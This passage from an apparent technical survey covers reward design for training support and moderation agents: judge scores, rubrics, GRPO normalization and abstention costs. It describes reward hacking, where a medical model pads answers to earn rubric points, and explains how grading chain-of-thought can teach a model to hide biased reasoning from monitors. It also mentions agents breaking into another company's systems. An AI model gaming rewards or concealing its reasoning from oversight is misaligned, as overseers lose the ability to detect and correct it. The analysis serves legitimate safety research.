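T-Tech repeated the scoring with three other models, two of them from different developers, to see whether the offline result depended on using GPT-5.5 as the judge. All three also flagged the final agent less often than the imitation-trained one. However, the flagged share for the final agent ranged from 1.5% with Kimi K3 to 9.5% with GPT-5.2, so such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used. The pattern also held in a second set of 500 conversations from two weeks later, where 7.1% of the final agent's answers were flagged, compared with 11.2% of the imitation-trained agent's.

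All of this comes from one company, one language, one base model and one narrow subject, with an agent that can only look things up. An agent that issues refunds also needs the check of the final records. Precision and the weighted checks could supply T in the previous section's refund reward, D × P × T, where T covers what the agent told the customer.

### Adding up checks or multiplying them

Other developers of support agents also use judge scores in their rewards, but they mostly add the parts together. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for food-delivery support at Meituan. It adds a simulated customer's satisfaction rating at the end of the conversation to a judge model's scores for each of the agent's turns, then subtracts a penalty if the agent gives compensation. The judge scores each turn 0, 0.5 or 1 against written principles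 such as empathy and compliance with business rules. No part of the reward specifically checks claims against evidence, so a false claim that pleases the customer could raise the reward unless the judge marks it down under one of the principles.

*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* describes a ByteDance support agent whose reward includes a separate penalty for hallucinations, with three times the weight of most other terms. Without this penalty, the hallucination rate rose from 19.7% to 32.7% in the paper's results table (the text gives 27.7%). The reward also uses a rubric, a list of separate checks that a language model writes for each case from the service rules and several sample replies. Removing the rubric lowered the overall score only from 83.64 to 81.88, perhaps because other terms already covered rule compliance and tool use.

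One of ByteDance's published rubrics scores replies to a customer who asks how many accounts she can verify with one identity card. Accuracy has a weight of 5 and completeness 4, while friendliness, brevity, a suitable form of address and two checks against irrelevant content have a combined weight of 15. If the judge added these up, a friendly, brief and wrong answer could earn 15 of the 24 points.

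An experiment on medical questions suggests that models will learn to make such trade-offs in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training a small model on rubrics that add up points. Its score on the kind of checklist used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctors' criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote answers four times as long, filled them with material that earned easy points, and often buried the urgent advice. Given the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

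Cutting the answers by 42% didn't change the doctors' score, so the length was mostly a symptom. Changing how the points were combined helped more. The model recovered about a third of the loss when the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group.

T-Tech's formula has a similar effect because it multiplies its terms. The voucher in the full reply cuts the reward by 30%, and no number of extra facts can make up for that. A support team with an additive rubric could do the same by adding up only the scores for tone and brevity, then multiplying the total by the scores for accuracy and the mandatory rules. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which also voids a group's credit for specified failures, scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, still well below the untrained model's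 54.1.

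## Scoring moderation decisions

A moderation decision seems easier to score than a support reply because experts have already labelled each training post as violating or permitted. A program can give the agent 1 if its label matches the experts' and 0 if it doesn't. Meta started with this reward, and its models almost stopped explaining their decisions.

### What a correct label leaves unchecked

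Shorter explanations made the models look more truthful. Liu and colleagues tracked factual errors in the explanations using a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a program that detects unsupported statements. The error rate fell during training, but the models had not become any better at basing their reasoning on the rules. The rate fell mainly because they made fewer statements that could be wrong. If each statement independently has a 10% chance of being false, an explanation with ten statements has a 65% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while one with a single statement has a 10% chance.

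A yes-or-no label also doesn't show whether the agent reached its decision for a good reason. Suppose the reported concert-ticket post comes from a ten-day-old account, so it counts as fraud under the 30-day rule. One rollout removes the post because of the account's age. Another removes it because of the low price, which is not enough under the rules, and a third removes it by guessing. All three earn a reward of 1. If a model applies the rules correctly in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest with a 50% chance of being right, it earns the reward in 80% of cases, and a quarter of those rewards are for guesses.

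Liu and colleagues point out that moderation has no "safety compiler" for checking the steps between a post and a decision. By contrast, a compiler automatically rejects certain mistakes in code, and software can check many steps of a mathematical argument.

Models that Meta trained by reward alone drifted off topic and ignored instructions. Models that imitated worked examples before the reward training kept to the expected steps, but their explanations contained more factual errors because they made plausible arguments for the expected label that the rules did not support. Such explanations could mislead a platform's reviewers.

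### Meta's four-part reward

To get longer and better-grounded reasoning, Meta combined four scores with equal weights:

R = ¼ (accuracy + format + length + rubric)

The accuracy score is the original point for the right label. The format score depends on whether the reasoning and answer appear in the required structure, and the length score is higher for outputs within a target range. For the rubric score, a judge model or a person checks whether the reasoning follows the instructions and applies the rules correctly. In a profile-matching task, for instance, one criterion is whether the reasoning compares the two profile images correctly.

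Meta tested the additions on two small open models. In the table, recall is the share of violations the model catches, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations. F1 is their harmonic mean.

| Model | Reward | Recall | Precision | F1, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | Accuracy and format | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) |
| Qwen 3 8B | The same, with length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
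| Qwen 3 8B | All four | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | Accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | The same, with length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | All four | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

For every 100 violations, the first model's misses fell from 42 to 29, and its wrongly flagged posts fell from about 77 to 60. That would be a useful gain, but the intervals overlap. If they are 95% intervals from independent tests, F1 rose by 0.12 ± 0.13 for the first model and 0.13 ± 0.125 for the second, so the evidence is borderline for both. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than this, since Meta presumably tested each reward on the same posts. The length score did not improve the first model's F1, so the case for the full reward depends mostly on the rubric.

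Other training settings may matter more than the reward. On the same task, Meta increased the number of samples behind each update from 128 to 1,024, and recall at 90% precision rose from 0.18 to 0.81. Recall at 90% precision is the share of violations the model catches when the platform sets the threshold so that 90% of flagged posts are violations. A team comparing two rewards therefore has to keep all other settings the same.

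Equal weights can also make a wrong decision score higher than a correct one. The four invented rollouts below concern the ticket post, which the agent should remove. All four have the right format.

| What the agent does | Label only | Meta's reward | Advantage under Meta's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the account's age and removes the post | 1 | 1.00 | +1.52 |
| Cites the low price, at length, and removes the post | 1 | 0.75 | +0.17 |
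| Goes through the rules, misreads the age and leaves the post up | 0 | 0.63 | −0.51 |
| Removes the post without giving a reason | 1 | 0.50 | −1.18 |

The third rollout makes the wrong decision, but it gets half the rubric score for applying most of the rules properly and still scores higher than a correct decision without an explanation. A platform that cares most about the decision could multiply accuracy by the average of the other three scores. This would give rewards of 1, 0.67, 0 and 0.33, with the wrong decision last. Liu and colleagues do not report testing a multiplied version.

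### When only 2% of posts break the rules

Most posts on a platform are permitted, so accuracy alone is misleading. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training posts are violations. An agent that permits every post is 98% accurate but catches no violations. An agent that catches 16 of the 20 violations and wrongly removes 49 of the 980 permitted posts is less accurate, at 94.7%.

Inverse-frequency weighting corrects for the rarity of violations by weighting each label in inverse proportion to its frequency. For example, if 2% of posts are violations and the two classes share the total weight equally, each violation has a weight of 25 and each permitted post about 0.51.

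| Agent | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always permits | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Catches 16 of 20 violations, wrongly removes 49 posts | 94.7% | 87.5% |

Meta uses such weights when it combines rewards, but their effect depends on where a team applies them. In standard GRPO, multiplying the whole reward for a case by 25 has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. The team has to multiply the advantage by the weight instead, or include the rare cases more often in training. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, a guide for developers who train its models with their own rewards, also recommends balancing the data or giving rare cases more weight.

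Neither method helps if every rollout permits the violating post, because all the advantages are then zero. If a model removes such a post in 5% of attempts, the chance that a group contains no removals is 66% with eight rollouts and 4% with 64. This may partly explain why performance on one of Meta's tasks rose from 0.17 with eight rollouts per case to 0.65 with 64. It fell to 0.55 with 128, and Liu and colleagues note that a judge model has trouble scoring so many rollouts.

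An agent can look much better on balanced training data than it will be in live use. On a test set with equal numbers of violations and permitted posts, 94% of the posts the second agent flags are violations. On the live platform, where 2% of posts are violations, it flags 65 of every 1,000 posts, and only 16 of those 65 (25%) are violations. The independent evaluation therefore needs the same mix of posts as the platform.

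### Scores bunched near 0 and 1

A platform turns a model's probability into a decision by setting a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is. But Meta's models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for nearly every post. They write their reasoning first and have usually stated a conclusion by the end of it. The probability then reflects how well the label fits that conclusion, and is a poor measure of whether the conclusion is right.

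Suppose a model scores 100 posts at 0.99 and 900 at 0.01, and 80 of the 100 high-scoring posts are violations. The platform wants at least 90% of its removals to be correct. With any threshold between the two scores, only 80% are correct, and a higher threshold removes nothing, so no threshold meets the target.

Meta's remedy was to sample several lines of reasoning for the same post and average the probabilities:

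score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

If four samples give 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.02, the post's average score is 0.745, so the platform can see that the model is uncertain. In the example above, averaging might leave 70 posts near 0.99, of which 66 are violations, and spread the other 30 across the middle of the range. If the platform then removed posts scoring above 0.9, 94% of removals would be correct, and it would catch 66 of the 80 violations.

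The measured benefit of averaging several samples was small. On one task, four samples raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05 compared with a single answer generated without randomness, and 32 samples did no better. A single random sample gained 0.03, so averaging added only about 0.02 and took four times the computation. Averaging may also help less after training by reward, because that training makes a model's answers more consistent. Before the training, the majority vote of 32 answers was right 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single answer. Afterwards, the figures were 83% and 82%.

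Changing the order of the answer helped far more, though on a different task. Meta asked the model for a first decision, then for answers to narrower questions, such as whether the post contains a link, and then for a final decision. Recall at 90% precision was 0.59 with this format and 0.05 without it. Because the tasks differed, the figures don't show which remedy would work better on a given platform, but changing the order requires only one, longer answer per post.

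### Learning from 61 disputed posts

Meta's reward-trained models needed only a few hundred labelled examples (200 for one task and 661 for another), and a further experiment suggests most of those were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues had an untrained model judge each of 677 posts six times. They called a post easy if all six answers were right, hard if all six were wrong, and disputed if the answers differed, then trained a model on each subset.

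| Training posts | Number | F1, with interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 (0.86–0.89) |
| Disputed and easy | 601 | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) |
| Disputed only | 61 | 0.88 (0.86–0.89) |

Training on only the 61 disputed posts worked as well as training on the full set. This is plausible because, under GRPO, the model learns nothing from posts it always gets right or always gets wrong. Liu and colleagues also conclude that removing hard posts consistently improves performance, but F1 was slightly lower without them (0.86 against 0.87). Their counts of easy, hard and disputed posts add up to 703, not 677, so at least one is wrong. They also don't explain why these F1 values are far above the 0.61 that the same model reached on the same task in the reward comparison.

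If the result holds elsewhere, it could save experts a lot of work. Finding disputed posts requires no labels, so a platform could run its model several times on each of thousands of unlabelled posts and send experts the ones it judges inconsistently. Experts should still see a few consistently judged posts, because a model can give the same wrong answer all six times. The hard posts are also worth rechecking, since some may be mislabelled.

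### Rewards for judging advertisements

Guessing correctly is harder when the agent must answer with more than yes or no. OpenAI's guide recommends adding classes or asking for a short written answer when a model could succeed by chance. Two Chinese companies have done this for video advertisements by requiring the agent to name the kind of violation.

*BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for the video platform Kuaishou. The model's reward is the sum of three scores. It earns 1 for correctly naming both the risk scenario, such as misleading marketing, and the exact violation, such as an exaggerated income claim, or 0.5 if only the scenario is right. It earns another point for the correct format. The last score comes from a critic, a second model that reads the first model's reasoning together with the correct labels and the moderation guidelines. The critic chooses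 principles for the case, such as clear cause and effect, and scores the reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1 on each.

*RAVEN++* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Tencent model that also has to find the moment in the video when the violation occurs. The model's reward has six parts, covering format, the yes-or-no decision, the main category, the sub-category, the timing and the reasoning. Their weights change during training. At first, format and the yes-or-no decision each have a weight of 1 and timing has none. By the last phase, format and the yes-or-no decision have fallen to 0.2, while timing and both category scores have a weight of 1.

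An advertisement can break several rules at once, so Tencent scores the categories by overlap, using a measure named after the psychologist Amos Tversky. In its usual form, the overlap is

correct / (correct + α × wrongly named + β × missed)

where α and β set the penalty for each error. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, a model that names one of two violations scores 1 / 1.7, or 0.59. A model that names both and adds a false one scores 2 / 2.3, or 0.87. Raising β therefore discourages misses, which helps when violations are rare. Ji and colleagues don't give their values.

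Tencent scores the reasoning by how similar its text is to reasoning written by a larger model, Qwen-72B. This takes little compute, but it has the same weakness as T-Tech's reward for sounding like an operator. "The seller has a licence" and "the seller has no licence" are similar sentences that call for opposite decisions. The larger model may also be wrong.

| Company | How the reward scores the reasoning | Change when the company added this score |
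|---|---|---|
| Meta | Rubric | F1 from 0.49 to 0.61, and from 0.54 to 0.60 |
| Kuaishou | Critic that knows the correct labels | F1 from 0.894 to 0.969 |
| Tencent | Similarity to a larger model's reasoning | Precision from 0.869 to 0.878, recall from 0.820 to 0.828 |

All three companies report better decisions after they began scoring the reasoning, though Tencent's gain is less than one percentage point. The tasks and starting points differ too much to rank the methods. Kuaishou's gain is the most striking. Its model got both labels right for 91.4% of advertisements, up from 80.1%. Part of this gain may arise because the critic is given the correct labels, so its score acts as a second, more finely graded reward for the right answer. Yang and colleagues give no intervals. They report that the model recognises only 78.1% of harmless advertisements in the yes-or-no test, which would mean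 it wrongly flags about one in five, but the same table gives 98.6% accuracy on advertisements without risk. A platform would need to resolve that conflict before using the model to remove advertisements.

Tencent also tested its model on live traffic for a day. Precision was 0.873 and recall 0.847, compared with 0.821 and 0.803 for its predecessor, but the test measured the whole system, not the reward alone. In the last stage of training, Ji and colleagues used imitation for cases where the model missed the violation or its main category, and kept reward-based training for cases it got nearly right. Imitation is a sensible choice for hard posts where GRPO has no better and worse answers to compare.

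OpenAI's guide lists enforcing nuanced moderation rules as one use of its training service. The example is SafetyKit, which sells moderation agents. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* reports that SafetyKit's F1 score rose from 86% to 90% in live use. The figure doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the data. OpenAI has since closed the service to new users and is winding it down.

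### Whether to score the reasoning

Meta, Kuaishou and Tencent all reward the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before its answer. OpenAI recommends against letting automated graders read this reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. The recommendation comes from *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026 for training its most capable models.

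Meta's position is meant to prevent empty explanations and decisions that are right for the wrong reasons. Comparing a decision with its label can't reveal either problem. OpenAI's position is meant to keep the reasoning useful as evidence of what a model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that reasoning may reveal things that training discourages in the final output, such as an intention to misbehave. If a grader also penalises such statements in the reasoning, the model can raise its reward by omitting them without changing its behaviour.

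This could happen in moderation, since Meta's prompt includes the account's stated country. Suppose a model has learned to treat sellers from one country as scammers, and its reasoning mentions the country. A rubric that penalizes this reasoning rewards the model equally for ignoring the country and for using it without mentioning it. In the second case, honest sellers from that country still lose their posts, and reviewers can no longer see why from the reasoning.

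There is little evidence so far that training has made reasoning much less informative. OpenAI accidentally scored the reasoning of some recent models during part of their training, and presented evidence that this had not made them harder to monitor. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also found that reinforcement learning at its current scale does not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Neither result shows what would happen under a reward like Meta's, which deliberately scores reasoning in every rollout and gives it a quarter of the weight.

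Leaving the reasoning unscored can also make a model hard to monitor, because its explanations may shrink to almost nothing. OpenAI found that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. Rewarding length may not fix this, since a model can pad its explanations.

A platform can get much of what Meta wants without scoring the agent's reasoning. It can have the agent include a short statement of reasons in its answer, naming the rule and the facts that show the violation, and give the judge model only that statement. The author of a removed post needs such a statement anyway. The statement may not reflect how the agent decided, but the platform can lower the reward when it gets a fact wrong. The unscored reasoning stays available for monitoring. None of the three companies tested this arrangement, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

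Scoring the reasoning seems a tolerable risk for a small classifier that only outputs a label, especially if the platform also tests for hidden shortcuts, for instance by changing the country in otherwise identical posts. The case for OpenAI's rule is stronger for an agent with tools, because such an agent can do harm that its final answer does not mention. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists monitoring of both reasoning and actions among the protections the company strengthened after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July.

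### Agents that investigate before deciding

Most published work on rewards for moderation is about training classifiers. The models from Meta, Kuaishou and Tencent receive the content, along with the rules or violation categories to apply, and return a judgment. They can't choose what to look up or request a reviewer's help. SafetyKit is closer to an agent, since OpenAI describes separate agents for risks such as scams and illegal products, but the 4-point rise in F1 doesn't measure how well those agents investigate.

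In the scam-report case, the agent has to look up the account's age and complaint history. This complicates the reward design because a correct label doesn't show that the agent looked them up.

But an investigating agent also leaves a log, which a program can check. A reward for the scam case could be

R = L × A × F

where L is 1 if the decision matches the expert label, A is 1 if the agent looked up the account before deciding, and F is 1 if the facts in its statement of reasons match what the lookup returned. An agent that leaves every post up without a lookup would earn 0. An agent that removes the post because "the account is ten days old" would earn 1 only if the records showed that age. The log can't prove that the agent used the fact it quoted. To test that, the platform can run the same post with an account age of ten days and again with an age of two years and no complaints, and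 see whether the decision changes.

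## Setting the price of errors, refusals and handovers to a human

The reward for the scam report gives 0 to every failure. An agent that leaves up a swindler's post scores the same as one that removes an honest seller's, and the reward assigns no separate value to sending the post to a reviewer. Few companies would consider these outcomes equally bad. Once the outcomes have different scores, those scores determine the probability of success above which acting is the agent's best choice.

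### How sure a support agent has to be

Suppose a correct resolution earns 1, a wrong one costs L, and a handover earns h. If the agent would resolve a ticket correctly with probability p, trying earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than h when

p > (h + L) / (1 + L)

| Handover earns (h) | Wrong resolution costs (L) | Trying pays when the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
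| 0.3 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 0 or more | Never pays |

When a wrong answer and a handover both earn zero, even a 1% chance of success makes guessing worthwhile, so an agent trained this way learns to guess and never hand over. The rule behind the formula is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that an option is never needed if some alternative costs no more, whatever the truth turns out to be. A handover that earns zero is such an option, because guessing never earns less.

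A shop can derive the reward values from money. For example, a correct resolution might be worth EUR 10 to it, and a wrong one might cost it EUR 20 in complaints and lost business. If an operator solves the case for EUR 7, a handover is worth EUR 3. Dividing by 10 gives rewards of 1 for a correct resolution, −2 for a wrong one and 0.3 for a handover. All the amounts must start from the same baseline. If the shop also adds the EUR 7 it saved to the value of a correct resolution, it counts the operator's pay twice, and the confidence threshold for resolving a ticket without a handover falls from 77% to 62%. Elkan found a similar mistake in a published dataset on bank loans, which assigned different costs to refusing good and bad borrowers, although a refusal leaves the bank with the same money either way.

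The value h applies only to handovers the agent could have avoided. When the rules require a human, as for claims above EUR 100, a handover is the correct outcome and should earn 1. (T-Tech also limited which handovers could earn credit.)

The same numbers affect whether the agent asks a question before acting. Suppose a customer has two recent orders and the agent is 85% sure which one arrived damaged. A reply would make it 95% sure, but 15% of customers never reply, and an unanswered question earns 0.

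| Cost of a wrong resolution | Refund the likelier order | Ask first | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| L = 2 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

The agent earns the most reward by guessing if mistakes carry no penalty, but by asking if each mistake subtracts 2 from the reward, even though asking loses some customers. A penalty for longer conversations would shift the balance back towards guessing.

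### Models rewarded for abstaining

Most experiments on this choice use factual questions, which a model can either answer or decline. *TruthRL* (2025) explains that under the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, GRPO cannot learn to prefer admitting ignorance to inventing an answer, because both earn 0. *TruthRL* therefore gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these values fix the confidence threshold for answering at 50% for every question, and proposes an abstention reward that varies with how often the model's attempts succeed.

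*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives abstaining the same 1 as a correct answer. A model trained on this formula should never risk an answer, but the paper's model abstained on only 55.2% of the questions in the PopQA test and 27.5% in GPQA. According to the paper, this happened because keeping the answers the model was already confident about required the least change in its behaviour. A support team shouldn't count on its agent doing the same, because the reward gives the agent no reason to keep trying to answer.

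*KARL* (2026) reports that fixed abstention rewards often drove models to abstain on every question. Learning then stops, because the rollouts no longer differ in reward. The same could happen to a support agent. With a handover reward of h = 0.3 and an error penalty of L = 2, an agent that solves 55% of its tickets averages 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35 by trying and 0.3 by handing over. Until it can tell easy tickets from hard ones, its best choice is to hand over everything. A team could start with L = 0, where trying averages 0.55, and raise L as the agent improves.

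For agents that search for information, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the abstention reward separately for each question, at 1 minus the success rate of an earlier model that could not abstain. Declining a question which that model got right 20% of the time earns 0.8, and declining one it got right 80% of the time earns 0.2. A further term lowers these values if the agent starts to refuse too often and raises them if it starts to refuse too rarely. This guards against collapse into always or never refusing, but the values depend on the earlier model's ability, not on what an operator costs.

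Fixed values let a developer control the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the abstention reward directly shifts this trade-off across several models and datasets. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) comes closest to a handover, because abstaining triggers a fallback and the reward represents the fallback's value.

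### Leave up, review or remove

Suppose a moderation agent's reward function deducts 10 points for a missed violation, 5 for a false removal and 1 for a human review. If p is the probability that a post breaks the rules, the expected penalty is 10p for leaving the post up and 5(1 − p) for removing it. Leaving it up has a lower expected penalty than a review when 10p < 1, or p < 0.1. Removing it has a lower expected penalty than a review when 5(1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.8. Between 0.1 and 0.8, the agent should send the post to a reviewer. If there are no reviewers, it should remove the post when p is above one third.

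Using a separate penalty for not deciding goes back to Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Under Chow's rule, a system should abstain whenever the expected loss of its best guess exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

The calculation assumes that reviewers are always right. If they misjudge a share e of each kind of post, the expected penalty for a review is 1 + e(10p + 5(1 − p)), and the middle zone shrinks.

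| Reviewers' error rate | Leave up below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 35% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At 35%, reviews are no longer worth their cost. A platform can estimate e as *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) did, by having a senior colleague check a representative sample of the reviewers' decisions. The sample should come from the middle zone, because reviewers probably make more mistakes on posts that are hard for the agent to classify.

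In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested cost-based referral on moderation data. They trained a small second model to predict whether a language model's decision was correct, using its token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it had flagged the evidence or the rule as inconclusive. Doubtful decisions went to a human reviewer. For GPT-4o-mini on a set of English texts, the reported cost fell to $38, from $132 with the best simpler method and $127 with no reviews. The number of reviews fell from 331 to 148.

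The saving over no reviews is probably much smaller than that. The cost formula adds the cost of each error that reaches users and subtracts the cost of each error a reviewer catches, so every catch counts twice. Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so a review saves money only if the model is wrong at least 64% of the time. Under their formula, 32% is enough. The published totals imply that reviewers caught roughly 100 of the 150 errors. If each catch counts once, the 148 reviews and the 50 remaining errors would cost about $123, hardly less than the $127 without reviews. The second model still does far better than the simpler method, which would cost about $219 on the same basis.

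All these thresholds also need accurate probabilities, but Meta's moderation models gave values bunched near 0 and 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. A platform can choose its two cut-offs by trying several pairs on labelled posts and keeping the pair with the lowest total cost. The best model can also change with the costs. In the *Safety-Flag* (2026) tests, Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost under most conditions, but OLMo-2-7B had a lower cost when at most 5% of content was harmful.

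Elkan recommends training a classifier without penalties for specific outcomes, then applying the penalties to its predicted probabilities. This suits a moderation classifier because the platform can change a penalty without retraining. An agent that removes posts itself has no later step for applying the penalties, so its reward has to include them: 0 for a correct decision, −1 for a review, −5 for a false removal and −10 for a missed violation.

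### How GRPO can erase the prices

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any multiplier applied to all of a ticket's rewards, just as it cancels the extra weight on rare violations. Suppose a shop multiplies each reward by the amount at stake so that expensive tickets count for more. In both groups below, one of four rollouts succeeds.

| Ticket | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantage of the success | Without the division |
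|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 10 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 4.33 | +1.73 | +7.50 |
| EUR 1,000 | 1,000, 0, 0, 0 | 433 | +1.73 | +750 |

The factor of 100 has disappeared, and the EUR 1,000 ticket has no more influence on the model than the EUR 10 one.

The division can also cancel the penalty for a wrong answer. With two rollouts, it keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. The size of the difference is also lost in larger groups that contain only two different rewards. Suppose some tickets are solvable and others are not, but the agent can't tell them apart. In each group, two rollouts try and two hand over, with h = 0.3 and L = 2.

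| Ticket | Reward for trying | Reward for handing over | Advantage of trying | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 1 | 0.3 | +1.00 | +0.35 |
| Not solvable | −2 | 0.3 | −1.00 | −1.15 |

With the division, the agent learns to try if more than half of such tickets are solvable. Without it, the agent learns to try only if the solvable share exceeds 1.15 / 1.50, or 77%, as the shop intended. Raising L to 20 would change nothing as long as the division remains. Moderation is especially prone to this problem because a post either breaks the rules or doesn't, so many groups will contain only two different rewards. The agent then can't learn that a missed violation is twice as bad as a false removal.

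The division also gives more weight to very easy and very hard cases. In a group split seven to one, with rewards of 1 and 0, the lone rollout's advantage has a magnitude of 2.65, compared with 1 in an even split (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). For large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight on a small improvement as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Raising success from 5% to 6% therefore counts more than twice as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

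The simplest fix is to leave out the division, as T-Tech did. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this version Dr. GRPO. Without the division, the shop should avoid using raw euro amounts as weights, because one large ticket would outweigh 100 small ones. Weights between 1 and 5 would be safer. The fixes for rare violations, weighting the advantages or repeating the cases, also work for expensive tickets, but neither restores the penalty in the second table.

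Experiments give some support for dropping the division. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the division pushes models towards overconfident predictions, which matters when thresholds are set on probabilities. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved results when the rewards were noisy scores from a model, but made little difference when they were rare and exact.

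However, *GDPO* (2026) reports a case where dropping the division failed. A small model was learning to call tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. With the division, it reached 30.2% accuracy and used the right format in 76.3% of cases. Without it, accuracy was about the same, at 29.3%, but the model used the right format in 0% of cases. Scaling each reward separately worked best, with 32.8% accuracy and the right format in 80.7% of cases, but if a penalty is one of those separate rewards, the scaling could again cancel its intended size. A team that drops the division should plot each part of the reward separately to notice if one stops improving.

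### A fixed penalty or a budget

A company may know its limit but not the right price. For example, it may have enough operators for 300 handovers a month, or enough money for vouchers in 30% of disputes. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that the same kind of strategy is best whether a designer prices abstentions, limits their number or limits the error rate. That strategy is to abstain when the expected loss exceeds some threshold. A budget therefore corresponds to a price, but the company still has to find it.

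InteractCS-RL, a method Gao and colleagues developed at Meituan, searches for that price during training. The agent handles disputes about late, damaged, missing or wrong food orders. Besides talking, it can only issue a voucher, at most one per conversation, and it cannot make refunds. A language model plays customers drawn from 43 personality profiles and four kinds of demand, ranging from people who insist on a full refund to people who mainly want the restaurant to hear about the problem.

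The reward's penalty for compensation, λ, applies in each turn where the agent issues a voucher, and it starts at zero. After each training step, the program compares the share of conversations with a voucher to the target of 30%. The gap, e, is +0.10 if the share is 40% and −0.05 if it is 25%. The program then sets

new λ = λ + a × e + b × (sum of all gaps so far) + c × (change in e)

and keeps the result between 0 and 5. The term with a reacts to current overspending and the term with b to overspending that persists. The last term dampens swings. Engineers use the same scheme, called a PID controller, in thermostats and cruise control.

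Gao and colleagues tested the agents on 80 simulated customers, three times each. The table shows results for the harder of two customer mixes.

| Agent | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.96 | 76.7% |
| LongCat-Flash | 2.18 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained by imitation | 2.00 | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, InteractCS-RL | 2.74 | 30.8% |
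| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by imitation | 2.15 | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, InteractCS-RL | 3.05 | 27.5% |

The trained agents left customers more satisfied and gave out far fewer vouchers. The larger one stayed within the 30% limit, but the smaller one slightly exceeded it here and reached 34.6% with the easier customers. The comparison with the untrained large models is less informative because the published prompt includes an instruction to control costs but not the limit itself.

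A second comparison, on the smaller model, isolates the effect of the penalty.

| Penalty for a voucher | Satisfaction | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Fixed | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Adjusted during training | 2.74 | 30.8% |

A simpler adjustment rule, without the controller, ended at 34.5%. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fixed penalty suppresses vouchers too strongly, but they report only one fixed penalty, and a smaller one might have ended near 30%. The satisfaction scores also differ little relative to the full method's standard deviation of 0.10 across runs. Ordinary GRPO scored 2.67. The better argument for the adjustable penalty is that it removes the need to search for the right value. When the researchers set targets of 20% and 30%, the voucher share settled at about 20% and 28%.

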